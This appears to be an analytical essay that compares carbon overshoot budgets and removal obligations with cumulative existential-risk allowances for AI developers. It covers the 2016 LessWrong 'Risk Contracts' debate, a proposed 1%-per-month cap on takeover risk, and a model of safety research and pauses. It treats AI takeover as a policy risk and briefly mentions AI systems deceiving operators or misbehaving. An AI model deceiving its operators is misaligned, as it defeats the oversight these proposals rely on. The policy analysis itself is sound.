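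To show directly that the prospect of carbon removal caused delay, we would need to know what governments would have done without it, and they had other reasons to delay. Cutting emissions costs money now and mostly benefits other countries and later generations. Fossil fuel companies lobby, and governments change. The gap between countries' pledges and their policies can also change for reasons that have little to do with removal. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) found in October 2026 that the gap had narrowed, but mainly because its calculations no longer included the pledge of the United States, which had left the Paris Agreement, according to the Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026).

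Governments have also pledged less than half of the carbon removal that ambitious scenarios need by 2050, so they do not appear to be deliberately substituting removal for cuts. But the prospect of removal could still deter cuts if governments merely assume that somebody will remove the carbon dioxide one day. On this evidence, deterrence is plausible and probably happens in some places, but how much it has contributed to the delay so far is unknown.

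### The case for planning a return

Defenders of overshoot planning argue that, given the state of the carbon budget, a government can no longer avoid overshoot by refusing to plan for it. JPI Climate's *10 Years after the Paris Agreement* (2026), from a European research partnership, reports that the lowest peak in the updated scenarios is about 1.7°C at even odds, and that no assessed pathway now settles at 1.5°C without first exceeding it. The remaining choice is between staying above 1.5°C and returning to it, and returning does less harm.

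Dropping the 1.5°C limit could also cause delay. If it became a missed target, a government could argue that the next one, 2°C, leaves plenty of room for further emissions. Small island states have urged richer countries to keep 1.5°C for this kind of reason, and a plan to return to it gives them something to hold those countries to.

Even a world that never tried to return from overshoot would need some carbon removal to balance the emissions that are hardest to eliminate. Every scenario in The State of Carbon Dioxide Removal's *Paris-consistent CDR scenarios* (2026) adds a billion tonnes or more a year of both tree-based and newer removal by 2050. An industry of that size takes decades to build, and Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) reports that it would have to grow faster than solar power. It would not be ready in time if building it waited until the emissions cuts were finished.

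Almost everyone in this debate agrees that carbon removal should come on top of emissions cuts, and they disagree mainly about whether governments can be trusted not to use removal as a substitute for cuts. Rogelj, in *Overconfidence in overshoot*, warned that pathways labelled as having little or no overshoot still carry about a one in six chance of reaching 2°C, and objected to strategies that miss their target by design. He also wants the world to prepare for long-term removal. Anderson and Peters accepted research into removal and its possible use.

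### What the UN and governments decided in 2026

On 2 September 2026 UNEP published *Limiting Overshoot*, its first report devoted to warming beyond 1.5°C. It recommended a path of "overshoot, peak and decline", with immediate cuts to keep the peak low and net removal afterwards. UNEP called this path "simply the best remaining option", according to the Otago Daily Times's *Global warming will exceed 1.5°C target, UN warns*. McNally's *Dangerous overshoot of 1.5°C warming threshold must be limited* reports that warming peaked at 1.7 to 1.8°C in the most optimistic scenario, and that Rogelj was a lead author of the UNEP report's opening chapter.

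According to IIASA's *UN report urges immediate action on overshoot*, UNEP's position is that removal must be "in addition to, not instead of" emission cuts, and that it can credibly help only if warming peaks well below 2°C. IIASA is a research institute whose staff contributed to the UNEP report. Stabilising at 1.5°C after passing it would take 15 to 24 billion tonnes of removal a year by 2100, seven to eleven times today's amount, according to figures in The New Republic's *Carbon Capture Won't Save Us Anytime Soon*. Even with no remaining emissions, planting and forest management at the current scale would take more than a century to lower warming by 0.1°C.

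Campaigners still feared that the message would encourage delay. Bill Hare, who runs the policy institute Climate Analytics, said that UNEP risked issuing a call to apathy (*UNEP climate overshoot report 'risks being call to apathy, not to arms'*, 2026). His institute complained that UNEP mentioned the need to phase out fossil fuels only once and sidelined analyses in which many sectors eliminate their emissions. *'Managing' Overshoot is Not a Strategy* (2026), by the environmental lawyers' group CIEL, argues that governments have a legal duty to phase out fossil fuels and should not gamble on removal.

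UNEP's Emissions Gap Report in October showed how far governments were from the recommended path. The lowest-overshoot pathway requires global greenhouse gas emissions to fall 45% below their 2025 level by 2035, and the Mail & Guardian reports that countries' pledges would achieve a cut of 11% to 15%. That pathway has a 66% chance of limiting peak warming to 1.7 to 1.8°C and about a 50% chance of returning warming to 1.5°C by 2100. It relies on removing about 320 billion tonnes. Every five years of emissions at today's rate adds about 0.1°C to peak warming.

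The annual UN climate conference, held in Antalya, Turkey, in November, then failed to agree on an overall political statement. According to the Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026), the final draft acknowledged that the world would exceed 1.5°C and needed to limit how far and for how long. The draft did not mention fossil fuels but called for far more carbon capture, which mostly means catching carbon dioxide at factories and power stations before it reaches the air. Down To Earth's *COP31 ends with no major deal* reports the European Union's objection that the text could give the impression that such technologies can substitute for emissions cuts.

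Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, instead blame the EU for threatening to walk out unless the text named the transition away from fossil fuels. They write for the Third World Network, which follows the talks from the perspective of developing countries. Many developing countries were ready to accept the draft despite its weakness on finance. Whichever account is right, the statement has no standing, so the world's governments have not jointly accepted overshoot as a plan or agreed on a maximum peak. Fear of deterrence was one reason the text failed, but the dispute over money was just as deep.

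### Separate targets for the peak and the decline

A target set only for 2100 leaves room for delay. In *A new scenario logic for the Paris Agreement long-term temperature goal* (2019), Rogelj, Huppmann and colleagues proposed scenarios that start with a maximum temperature instead. Emissions up to net zero determine whether the world stays within that maximum. Whether temperatures then stabilize or decline is a separate decision.

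Two plans can both end the century on the 130 billion tonne budget for 1.5°C even though one emits far more than the other. The first emits 350 billion tonnes before net zero and then removes 220 billion, while the second emits 570 billion and removes 440 billion. Both meet a target set for 2100, and a model that discounts the future will often select the second. But the second peaks at 1.7°C rather than 1.6°C and needs about 9 billion tonnes of net removal a year from the early 2050s. A cap of 1.6°C would rule it out from the start, regardless of what its backers promise about removal.

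McLaren, Tyfield and colleagues (2019) proposed a similar separation in *Beyond "Net-Zero"*, with one target for cutting emissions and another for removal. A country that emits 100 million tonnes a year can reach net zero by cutting 90 and removing 10, or by cutting 50 and removing 50. If the removal fails, the country emits 10 million tonnes a year under the first plan and 50 million under the second. A separate target for cuts prevents the second plan from counting as equally good.

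Neither kind of target is self-enforcing. Governments that miss a cap on the peak can raise it, and something like this has already happened informally. The IPCC's category of limited overshoot allowed about 0.1°C above 1.5°C, and UNEP's best case is now 0.2 to 0.3°C above. A cap on the peak also doesn't make anyone pay for lowering temperatures afterward.

### Carbon removal obligations

*Operationalizing the net-negative carbon economy* (Bednar et al., Nature, 2021) proposes a carbon removal obligation, under which an emitter that goes over the budget takes on a debt measured in tonnes. The emitter must remove the same amount by a set date, and it pays a charge for each year the carbon stays in the air until then.

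Suppose a company emits one million tonnes in 2030, after the budget has run out, and must remove the same amount in 2060. Assume again that removal costs $200 a tonne and that the company discounts at 5% a year. Without a charge, the $200 million bill in 2060 is worth $46 million in 2030, or $46 a tonne. The company will therefore make any cut that costs less than $46 a tonne and emit the rest.

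Now add a charge of $10 a tonne each year, which is 5% of the removal cost. The company pays $10 million a year for 30 years, worth $154 million in 2030. Adding the $46 million for the removal brings the total to exactly $200 million. The charge cancels the advantage of waiting, so the company will make every cut that costs less than removal. This works for any number of years, because the company is in effect paying interest on a loan. A lower charge cancels only part of the advantage, and a company that may go bankrupt has a further reason to wait, because it may never have to pay. The table gives the cost that the company sees in 2030 for each tonne it emits:

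| Yearly charge per tonne | Company certain to survive | Company with a 2% chance of bankruptcy each year |
|---|---|---|
| None | $46 | $25 |
| $5 | $123 | $86 |
| $10 | $200 | $148 |

The fragile company has a 55% chance of lasting 30 years, so on average about 450,000 of its million tonnes would go unremoved. The yearly charge helps because the company pays most of it long before the removal is due. Raising the charge to about $14 would bring the fragile company's expected cost back to $200, but if the company failed, its tonnes would still go unremoved unless whoever collected the charge had saved the money to pay for removing them.

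A government could demand a deposit instead. If the company put down $46 a tonne in 2030 and the fund earned 5% a year, it would hold $200 a tonne in 2060. But the money would be locked up when the removal industry needs investment. Bednar prefers to turn the carbon debt into a regulated financial product, which would tie up less capital and steer money towards removal projects. He also expects this to make the scheme harder to abolish, presumably because investors would lose money if a government cancelled the debts. He suggests that the state build up removal before private obligations take over.

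In Bednar and colleagues' model, charging interest on carbon debt led to much faster emissions cuts in the near term, and removal started earlier and grew less steeply. This is the opposite of planned removal delaying cuts, but the model assumes an idealised market in which a regulator can enforce a debt for decades.

A common fund can cover ordinary bankruptcies, since some companies fail while others survive. Anderson and Peters worried about a harder case, in which removal turns out to cost $600 a tonne or cannot grow to the necessary size, and every company's debt triples or becomes impossible to repay at the same time. Deposits sized for $200 a tonne would cover a third of the $600 cost, and a fund that insured the companies would fail along with them. The state could then take over the debts, leaving taxpayers in 2060 to pay, or cancel them and leave the carbon in the air. A regulator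 can prepare by setting the charge and the deposit for a high removal cost from the beginning, which makes emitting more expensive now and leaves less carbon to remove later.

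## Whether surviving a risk restores the allowance

A company with a carbon removal obligation owes each tonne until somebody removes it, because the tonne is still in the air. If a developer runs a 1.5% risk of catastrophe for a year and no catastrophe happens, nothing comparable remains, so the developer could argue that its allowance is fully restored. Users of LessWrong, an online forum that discusses existential risk, debated this in 2016 in the comments on a post whose scheme was based on carbon permits.

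### Risk contracts

The pseudonymous user SquirrelInHell published *Risk Contracts*, subtitled "A Crackpot Idea to Save the World", on 30 September 2016. It proposed that people hold tradable budgets of existential risk. Anyone who wanted to run an experiment that might destroy the world could go ahead after buying enough budget to cover the probability, much as a power station buys permits for its carbon dioxide.

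In the post's illustration, a holder starts with a budget of 5 in a trillion, subtracts the probability that each action destroys the world, and must never let the balance fall below zero. Before giving part of the budget to another person or to an AI they build, holders must also deduct for the chance that the recipient will break the rules. This improves on ordinary permit trading, where a seller doesn't care what the buyer does next.

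The size of the limit was less well worked out. In the comments, SquirrelInHell suggested giving each person alive in 2016 an allowance of one in a quadrillion (10^-15), or about 7 in a million for the whole population. The post's own figure would have totalled nearly 4% if everybody had received it. When a commenter asked where such numbers came from, if not from weighing costs against benefits, SquirrelInHell conceded that the choice was arbitrary.

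Trading brings another problem, which came up again years later in the discussion of *Secondary Risk Markets* (2023), a LessWrong post by the user Vaniver about insurers betting against each other on rare disasters. If a regulator sold a fixed number of permits to train AI systems, they would probably go to the companies that expected the most profit, whether or not those were the safest. SquirrelInHell's version is somewhat better because a safer project needs less of the budget. Bets can't replace the regulator either, since nobody can collect on a bet that everyone will die, and anyone who bets on survival will have won every bet so far, however bad the odds were.

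SquirrelInHell was thinking mainly of AI systems that build other AI systems. Suppose that each system uses half its budget and passes the other half to its successor, and that each extra unit of safety work halves the chance of a system going wrong. Each generation then needs one more unit of work than the last, so the total grows roughly with the square of the number of generations. If the first system needs 10 units, a hundred generations need 5,950 in total.

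If the budget renewed for every generation, 10 units each would be enough, or 1,000 for a hundred generations, but the risk would accumulate. With a single 1% budget, the first generation runs a 0.5% risk and each later one runs half the risk of the one before, so the total never exceeds 1%. If every generation instead runs a 0.5% risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a hundred generations is 39%.

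A lasting limit can take less work than this example implies, because the shares can shrink more slowly than by half each time. If the systems use a half, a sixth, a twelfth and so on (the nth uses 1/(n(n+1)) of the original budget), the shares still never add up to more than the whole budget. The hundredth system then needs about 12 more units of work than the first, instead of 99.

### The argument over renewal

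The commenter who had asked about the numbers also thought that budgets were the wrong tool altogether. Suppose driving to the cinema on Friday adds a one in ten million risk of dying. On Thursday that risk is a reason not to go, but once you are home safely on Saturday, your whole future is still ahead of you. The commenter concluded that "the budget replenishes" and that ignoring this is a mistake about probability.

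SquirrelInHell replied that the allowance does not replenish at all, because an action uses up the share of possible futures that it spoils, weighted by their probability. One ten-millionth of the futures open on Thursday contain a fatal crash on Friday. Once you get home, you know that you are not in one of them, but their share of Thursday's futures has not changed.

The critic answered with the example of Russian roulette. A player loads one bullet into a six-chambered revolver and spins the cylinder before each pull of the trigger, so each pull has a one in six chance of killing them. The subtraction rule in *Risk Contracts* allows six pulls to a player whose budget is 1, meaning the whole of their future. A seventh pull would bring the total subtracted to 7/6, which is more than their whole future. But the player has a (5/6)^7 chance of surviving seven pulls, about 28%, so the true risk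 of death is about 72%.

The critic also noticed that the amount deducted from the allowance depends on how the player describes the game. The deduction for seven pulls is 7/6 if they are counted separately but 72% if they are counted as a single event, so a holder could reduce it by relabelling the pulls.

The objection is correct, but the problem it identifies is easy to fix without renewing the allowance. Subtraction ignores the product rule and counts every pull as though the player were certain to be alive for it. Judged from the start, the chance of dying is 16.7% on the first pull, 13.9% on the second and 5.6% on the seventh. The seven chances add up to 72%, the same as for the single event, so relabelling no longer changes the total.

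SquirrelInHell knew about the discrepancy and called it negligible for small probabilities, which is true for risks of one in a trillion. But at 1% a month, adding the risks over ten years gives 120%, while the true figure is about 70%. Anyone who applies the scheme to the risks people now discuss for AI therefore has to use the product rule.

Correcting the arithmetic does not resolve the real disagreement. A player who has survived six pulls faces a one in six risk on the seventh, the same as a newcomer faces on the first. The critic says the six earlier pulls no longer matter, while SquirrelInHell says they have used up most of the budget.

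### What each side gets right

The critic is right about the next choice. The player cannot change the six earlier pulls, and only the remaining risk can still kill them. If one pull was worth taking at the start, and the stakes and odds are the same, another is worth taking now.

This reasoning can lead a player to keep pulling the trigger until they die, which many people would find alarming. Suppose the player values their life at L, and each pull pays g to their family whether or not they survive. A pull is worthwhile if g is more than L/6. Since nothing in that comparison changes after a pull, a player who accepts one will accept every one that follows. The fatal shot comes on the sixth pull on average, by which time the family has received more than L. By the player's own values this is a good deal, even though it makes death certain. A person who reasons like this has no use for a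 risk budget, and the critic made the same point by saying that people should go to the cinema if the benefits outweigh the costs.

But a risk allowance is usually a limit that some people place on others. An AI developer collects a large share of the profit from running a risk, while everybody else shares the loss. SquirrelInHell made a version of this point, asking what would happen if every person found a one in a thousand risk of destroying the world acceptable for an enormous private gain. If a thousand people independently took that risk, the chance of catastrophe would be 63%.

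A promise shows more directly why past risk can count. Suppose the player promises their family to run at most a 20% risk of death from the game. The first pull carries a 16.7% risk, and they survive. The next day they consider a second pull, which also carries a 16.7% risk and so is under 20% on its own. But the two pulls together carry a 30.6% risk, so taking the second would break the promise as the family understood it. The 20% limit applied to the whole period, judged from its start. It can only constrain the second pull if the first still counts after the player has survived it.

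So the critic and SquirrelInHell were answering different questions. Someone deciding whether to take the next risk on its merits needs to know the remaining risk, but checking whether an actor has kept to a limit that others agreed to in advance requires the risk over the whole period.

Survival does sometimes justify a lower estimate of the danger ahead, which separately supports the critic's complaint that budgets "don't update on survival when they should". Suppose that assessors think it equally likely that a company's work carries a catastrophic risk of 0.1% a month or 2% a month. Their average estimate is 1.05%. A year without catastrophe is somewhat more likely if the true figure is 0.1%, so afterwards the average should fall to about 0.94%, even if the company has changed nothing. This reduction restores far less than the roughly 12% risk that the assessors would have assigned to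 that year at the start.

### A renewed limit caps only the rate

An allowance that renews after each period survived limits an actor's risk per period but not its total risk. An actor that uses all of a 1% monthly allowance runs a total risk of about 30% over three years and 70% over ten, yet it could truthfully report every month that it had stayed within its allowance.

A rate limit can still be useful. It is easier to enforce, since the regulator doesn't need records from years ago, and it works better when nobody knows how long the activity will last. It also stops an actor from running a very large risk all at once. But the public can't work out from the limit how likely the catastrophe is to happen at some point unless they also know when the activity will end.

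### One per cent a month

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose monthly cap on risk appears in Gan's economic model, set out the idea in *How to pace the US frontier*, a post from the summer of 2026. It came out a week after more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. The post lists four possible policies, from a temporary pause to limits on how companies use their computing power. The group considers the ideal policy, though difficult to run well, to be a maximum level of risk, for example that each company "must incur less than 1% existential risk per month". Outside assessors with extensive access to the companies would estimate the risk over a specified future period.

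The assessors consider only future risk, so the months already survived do not affect the calculation. A company that ran a 0.9% risk in June can run another 0.9% risk in July. In the terms of the 2016 exchange, the allowance replenishes.

The group derives the figure from a rough forecast. It supposes that, at full speed, companies would take 18 months to get from an AI that fully automates coding to one that beats top human experts at virtually every intellectual task. It puts the chance of an irreversible AI takeover during those 18 months at 75%. It thinks the US could reduce that chance to around 40% with the cap in place while staying ahead of China. Dividing 40% among three leading companies gives an average of roughly 1% per company per month.

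The division works if the period is still 18 months. Three companies at 1% each run about 3% a month between them, and 18 months of that gives 1 − 0.97^18, or about 42%. But 18 months is how long the transition takes at full speed, and the policy is supposed to slow companies down. The same post estimates that the US could halt for about a year before China caught up, so a slowed transition might last 30 months. The table shows the risk if all three companies use the whole cap throughout, and the cap that would keep the total at 40%:

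| Length of the transition | Total risk with three companies at 1% a month | Monthly cap per company for a 40% total |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 42% | 0.94% |
| 30 months | 60% | 0.57% |
| 46 months | 75% | 0.37% |

The last row is included because 46 months at the cap carries the same total risk as 18 months at full speed. A 75% risk over 18 months is about 2.5% per company per month. If a company's monthly risk is proportional to its speed, cutting that risk to the 1% cap means going about two and a half times slower. The transition then takes 46 months, and the total risk is still 75% even though every company obeys the cap.

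The cap helps only if going slower makes each step of progress safer, rather than spreading the same danger over more months. The AI Futures Project gives reasons to expect this. A company under the cap could choose slower but safer AI designs, spend more on monitoring, or withdraw a model caught misbehaving, and the whole field would have more time for safety research with help from capable AI systems. These reasons seem good to sceptics as well as enthusiasts, but bringing the risk down to 40% depends on these changes, and the monthly limit does not guarantee them.

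The cap also applies to each company separately. If the number of frontier companies rose from three to five, each running a 1% risk a month, the total risk over 18 months would rise from 42% to 60%. The group suggests relaxing the cap if China accelerates. The 40% is a forecast of what the policy might achieve, so nobody would be breaking a rule if the true total turned out to be higher.

If the three companies equally shared a total limit of 40%, each could run a 1% risk each month for about 17 months. After that it would have to stop doing anything with a measurable risk, which might include operating the models it already had. This would give each company a reason to stay well under 1% in the early months, which the monthly cap does not. But a government that believed China was about to overtake would probably not enforce the stop, and a limit that everyone expects the government to abandon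 may restrain companies less than a looser one that it keeps. This is the best argument for a monthly cap, though I doubt it settles the matter.

The group itself calls 1% a month "enormously high" and compares it with the US aviation regulator's limit on catastrophic failures, which is one in a billion per flight-hour. Spread evenly over a month, 1% is about 14,000 times that hourly rate. The aviation limit also renews with every flight-hour, and people accept this because a crash, terrible as it is, leaves an industry and a public that can investigate it and ground the other aircraft.

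### Allowances that do renew

Engineers who run large websites use a renewing allowance called an error budget, which Google popularised. Suppose a team promises that its service will work 99.9% of the time over any 30 days. The error budget is the remaining 0.1%, about 43 minutes of downtime. If a faulty update takes the service down for 40 minutes, the team stops releasing risky updates until the outage is more than 30 days old, and then it has its 43 minutes again.

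An error budget can renew each month because the team has promised a rate of failure, and users who couldn't reach the site for 40 minutes in June can reach it in July. Over ten years the same budget permits about 88 hours of downtime, which users accept. Error budgets also count only outages that happened. A developer that kept an error budget for human extinction this way would find it unspent every month until the extinction, however much risk it had taken.

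Statistics offers a closer parallel. A researcher who tests many hypotheses in sequence will sometimes mistake a chance result for a discovery. One safeguard is to limit the probability of making even one false discovery to, say, 5% across the whole series. Each test permanently uses up part of the 5%, so in an endless series the researcher has to give later tests smaller and smaller shares, as with the successive AI systems in *Risk Contracts*. Eventually the tests become so strict that the researcher discovers hardly anything.

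Foster and Stine (2008) proposed a more forgiving rule called alpha-investing, named after the Greek letter that statisticians use for the permitted chance of a false alarm. In a typical version, the researcher starts with a wealth of 0.0475. Each test at the 1% level that finds nothing reduces this wealth by about 0.0101, so four failures in a row leave about 0.007. Each discovery adds 0.05, enough for several more tests. The researcher can keep testing indefinitely as long as discoveries keep coming.

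The rule can be generous because its guarantee is weaker than a guarantee that there will probably be no false discoveries at all. It limits the expected number of false discoveries to about 5% of the expected total, plus a small constant, so one false discovery is tolerable among 20, and ten among 200. Later studies can correct the false discoveries, and the true ones are still valuable. For catastrophic risk, only the stronger guarantee would be useful, because nineteen safe months don't compensate for a twentieth in which everyone dies.

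Alpha-investing also increases the researcher's allowance when they find something, whereas the 2016 critic's budget refills merely because the player is still alive. It is better to ask whether a developer should be able to earn more allowance by showing that its work has become safer than whether it should get more for having been lucky.

### The sunk-cost charge

Refusing to renew an allowance can look like a sunk-cost error, which means letting an unrecoverable past cost affect a decision about the future. Suppose two developers with identical technology are each considering a project with a 0.5% risk and large benefits. One has used up its 3% allowance by running two 1.5% risks in earlier years, and the other is new. The next project would be equally dangerous to the world in either case, so it is hard to see why only the newcomer should be allowed to proceed.

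If the aim is to choose the better of two futures, starting from today, a regulator has no good reason to turn down the experienced developer and accept the newcomer. The risk is the same 0.5%, and the newcomer may be less competent.

The reply is that an allowance that resets after every year survived sets no maximum on total risk. Before either developer began, the public could have asked what the maximum was, and people who would have accepted 3% might well have refused a plan without one. A developer that stays within the agreed figure is keeping an agreement, which is no more a sunk-cost error than repaying a loan after the money has been spent.

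This reply is compatible with changing the limit. The people who accepted the 3% are still alive, and they could consider the remaining risk, as the critic recommends, and decide that the next project is worth another 0.5%. But the decision would be theirs, and the developer would not be entitled to the increase just because nothing had gone wrong. A safe year was by far the most likely outcome anyway, so survival gives the public no new reason to agree beyond a small shift in the estimated hazard.

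Some defenders of budgets make a more modest case, that budgets help people make better decisions. In another LessWrong discussion, about limiting one's own risk of catching COVID-19, a user called optimization process objected that a budget makes you focus on whether you will exceed it instead of on the real costs and benefits. Another user replied that people are bad at weighing tiny risks one at a time. Whether a party seems worth an hour of life expectancy depends on your mood, but with a weekly budget you can ask whether you would rather go to the party or the supermarket. Company executives are also influenced by their moods, and by investors, so a fixed total could lead to better decisions than a fresh calculation every month.

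The objection is still right that a fixed total gives no guidance once someone has exceeded it. A developer that has run a 4% risk against an allowance of 3% has broken the limit whether it stops there or goes on to 40%. The Effective Altruism Forum post *failing with abandon* describes the same problem in everyday life. Someone means to be in bed by midnight, sees that it is 12:15, and keeps playing until four in the morning because they have already missed the target. For a developer over its limit, each further percentage point of risk is as bad as the one that broke the limit.

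A regulator can judge each new project by the remaining risk while keeping a running record of whole-period risk, so that nobody mistakes a series of renewals for a single small allowance. If it expects to grant a developer a new 3% allowance every year for ten years, the total risk is about 26%, and it can publish that figure before the first year begins.

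## What safety gains can buy: lower future risk, not a refund

A regulator that records risk over a whole period must decide how to record a developer's safety gains, meaning demonstrated falls in the hazard of its present or later work. The developer might ask for credit, which is permission to run further risk in return for such a gain. The regulator should grant credit in some cases, and it can identify them with simple arithmetic.

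### Why a safety gain should count

The results of safety research can be useful long after the research ends. If researchers learn how to detect that an AI system is deceiving its operators, they can check this year's model and perhaps every later one. A company that spends a year on such research therefore lowers the risk of much of what it does afterwards. Under a rule that ignored this, a careful company would use up as much of its risk allowance as a careless one for the same activity, and companies would have less reason to do the research.

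When an allowance is measured in risk, safety research already lets a developer continue for longer without adding to the allowance, because each month of work uses up less of it. Suppose a developer has a risk allowance of 0.5% left and runs a risk of 1% a year. It can continue for about six months. If it halves the annual risk, it can continue for about a year, and if it cuts the annual risk to a tenth, for about five years.

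The regulator needs a separate credit for safety gains only if it limits something other than risk. Because risk is hard to measure, a regulator might cap the computing power a developer can use, after estimating that the cap corresponds to a 2% risk. If the developer then halves the danger of each unit of computing power, the cap becomes twice as strict as intended, and the regulator could reasonably double it. The developer could then use more computing power while the total risk stays at 2%.

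### A ledger with a 2% allowance

Suppose a developer may run a risk of 2% over two years, and suppose that it survives the first. The table gives the whole-period risk, using the product rule, for several combinations:

| First year | Second year | Whole-period risk | Within the allowance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 1.5% | 2.98% | No |
| 1.5% | 0.75% | 2.24% | No |
| 1.5% | 0.5% | 1.99% | Yes |
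| 3% | 1.5% | 4.46% | No |
| 3% | 0.5% | 3.49% | No |
| 3% | 0 | 3.00% | No |

A developer that runs a 1.5% risk in its first year uses about three quarters of a 2% allowance. Halving the risk in the second year is an improvement but not enough, because only about 0.51% still fits, which requires a cut of about two thirds. To continue beyond two years, the developer has to keep improving. If it cuts its annual risk to a quarter every year (1.5%, then 0.375%, then about 0.09%), its total risk stays under 2% however long it continues. If it only halves its annual risk every year, the total passes 2% in the second year and approaches 3% in the long run.

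If the risk in the first year was 3%, no later safety gain can bring the risk for the whole period down to 2%. The second year's risk would have to be about minus 1%, and a probability cannot be negative. An emitter that has overshot its carbon budget can remove carbon dioxide until its net total is back within the budget, although some of the damage from the overshoot remains. It can also use removal to make room before the budget runs out. A safety gain can only make room beforehand, much as insulating a house cuts later emissions but leaves the carbon dioxide from earlier winters in the air.

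Counting a safety gain twice can make lower future risk look like a refund. Suppose the developer runs a 1.5% risk in the first year and 0.75% in the second, when it had planned to run 1.5% in both. It asks the regulator to subtract the 0.75 percentage points it avoided. The total would then be 1.5 + 0.75 − 0.75 = 1.5%, apparently leaving half a percentage point of the allowance unused. But the second year's 0.75% already includes the gain, and the true risk over the whole period is 2.24%.

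A safety gain is still worthwhile after an overshoot. Cutting the second year's risk from 1.5% to 0.5% lowers the total risk over the period by about one percentage point, whether the first year's risk was 1.5% or 3%. The regulator has as much reason to want the improvement as it had before the overshoot, but allowing the developer to continue would still mean raising the limit.

Part of the danger from a past decision may still lie ahead, and a developer can reduce that part. Suppose a company releases a model that carries a 1% risk in each year of use and plans to use it for three years. The planned risk for the whole period is 2.97%, which is over the allowance. If the company withdraws the model after the first year, the total falls to 1%, because the model won't be used in the other two years. This is the closest a developer can come to taking carbon back out of the air. It doesn't work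 if somebody has stolen the model or the company has published it, since the company can't withdraw other people's copies.

Assessors can also find out that they misjudged a past year's risk. If the first year's 3% turns out to have been 1.2%, the developer was within its allowance all along, and the regulator should correct the record. A correction can just as easily raise the estimate, and a developer cannot earn a correction by making its next model safer.

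### Safety knowledge as a stock

Gan's economic model of AI development gives one estimate of how far research could stretch an allowance in practice. It covers the same transition as the AI Futures Project's forecast, from fully automated coding to AI that beats top human experts. Throughout this period, a company running at full speed devotes 45% of its computing power to serving customers, 50% to capability research (building stronger models) and 5% to safety research. Its total computing power doubles every six months.

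Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S, which lowers the hazard of every later model:

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S)

F is the capability of the company's strongest model. The first term, h(F), is the monthly state hazard of having such a model in use. The second term is the step hazard of advancing to a stronger one. It equals k(F), the danger per unit of progress, multiplied by the speed of progress. The last factor is the protection that knowledge provides. Each 0.69 added to S halves both hazards.

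A company that develops at half the speed takes the same steps over twice as many months. Without new knowledge, its total step hazard would stay the same and its total state hazard would double, so its total risk would rise. Slowing down helps in Gan's model mainly because researchers have more time to learn before the most dangerous models arrive. During a pause, state hazard continues but falls as knowledge grows, as Gan explains in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a companion paper on agreements between countries.

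When safety research gets its usual 5% of the company's computing power, a month of it removes 8.3% of all later hazard. About eight months of research halves later hazard, and a year cuts it to about 36% of what it would have been. Giving safety all the computing power, twenty times the usual share, speeds up learning by a factor of only 2.7, so a halving takes 2.9 months. The speedup is this small because Gan assumes that half of the usual learning needs no dedicated computing power, since researchers learn from the models already in use, and that the other half has diminishing returns.

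The scenario uses the AI Futures Project's figures for full-speed development, which are 18 months and a 75% risk of catastrophe. The hazard starts at about 0.5% a month and ends at a level that would give a 70% chance of catastrophe if it lasted one more month. Three quarters of the cumulative hazard comes in the last three months. Even so, Gan's formulas imply that full-speed development would use up a 2% allowance in about three and a half months, long before the most dangerous models exist.

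### Learning first, then developing

Gan asks what it would take to keep the hazard under a ceiling of about 4.9% a month for three companies together, or 1.6% each, somewhat looser than the AI Futures Project's 1%. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard alone would be 57 times the ceiling. Bringing it down to the ceiling means halving it about 5.8 times. At 2.9 months per halving, that takes at least 17.2 months (calculated from unrounded figures), even if the company puts all its computing power into safety the whole time.

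Gan also assumes that development can run at most a year late before a rival catches up, which gives the company a deadline of 30 months in all. The 17.2 months fit if safety research is at least 57% as productive as Gan assumes. Below that level, no policy can meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

The policy that comes closest to this theoretical minimum is to learn first and then develop. For 12 months the company puts all its computing power into safety research and builds no stronger model. It then follows the original development schedule a year late. Because its computing power has quadrupled, development now needs only 12.5% of it instead of 50%, and the company gives the rest to safety research. The hazard doubles when development resumes, because step hazard starts again, and then climbs until it reaches the ceiling at the end.

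If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, the risk over the whole period is 2% under this policy, against 75% at full speed. The policy's risk rises to 8% if research is only 69% as productive, the lowest productivity at which the policy stays under the ceiling.

In this scenario, a 2% allowance that would last three and a half months at full speed could cover roughly the whole 30 months if the company first spends a year learning how to protect its model. This is the best numerical case I know of that safety work makes an allowance last longer. The learning year alone uses almost half of the 2%, because the company is still operating a model while it learns how to protect it.

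The policy gives customers nothing for 30 months, and over five years they lose 13% of the value of the services they would otherwise have had. That loss is modest only because AI services grow so much in the later years. Shortening the learning phase to 7.5 months and then giving customers 39% of the computing power during development reduces their loss to 4.1%, but raises the risk from 2% to 8%.

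### Safety first or danger first

If a company emits two tonnes of carbon dioxide and removes one, its net total is one tonne in whatever order it acts. The order affects how high the total rises along the way. With risk, the order changes the final total too. Suppose a developer plans two years of development, each carrying a 1.5% risk, and one year of safety research. The research year carries a 0.1% risk and cuts the risk of each later development year to 0.5%:

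| Order of the three years | Yearly risks | Whole-period risk |
|---|---|---|
| Safety, development, development | 0.1%, 0.5%, 0.5% | 1.10% |
| Development, safety, development | 1.5%, 0.1%, 0.5% | 2.09% |
| Development, development, safety | 1.5%, 1.5%, 0.1% | 3.07% |

The developer does the same work in each order, but only the first order fits within a 2% allowance. If the regulator gave the same credit for the safety year regardless of when it came, it would treat a plan with 1.10% risk and a plan with 3.07% risk as equal.

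Gan's model gives a more detailed test. Suppose the company stops capability research for 12 months, gives the freed computing power to safety research, and then carries on along its old path. Gan reports the result of pausing at the start, and the same formula gives the results for later pauses:

| When the 12-month pause begins | Risk run before the pause | Whole-period risk |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 | 15% |
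| Month 6 | 4% | 19% |
| Month 12 | 15% | 31% |
| Month 15 | 29% | 50% |
| No pause | | 75% |

During an early pause, the company operates a weaker model, and the knowledge it gains protects more of the development still to come. A pause that starts in about month 17 or later increases overall risk, because the company operates a very dangerous model for an extra year and little development remains for the new knowledge to protect.

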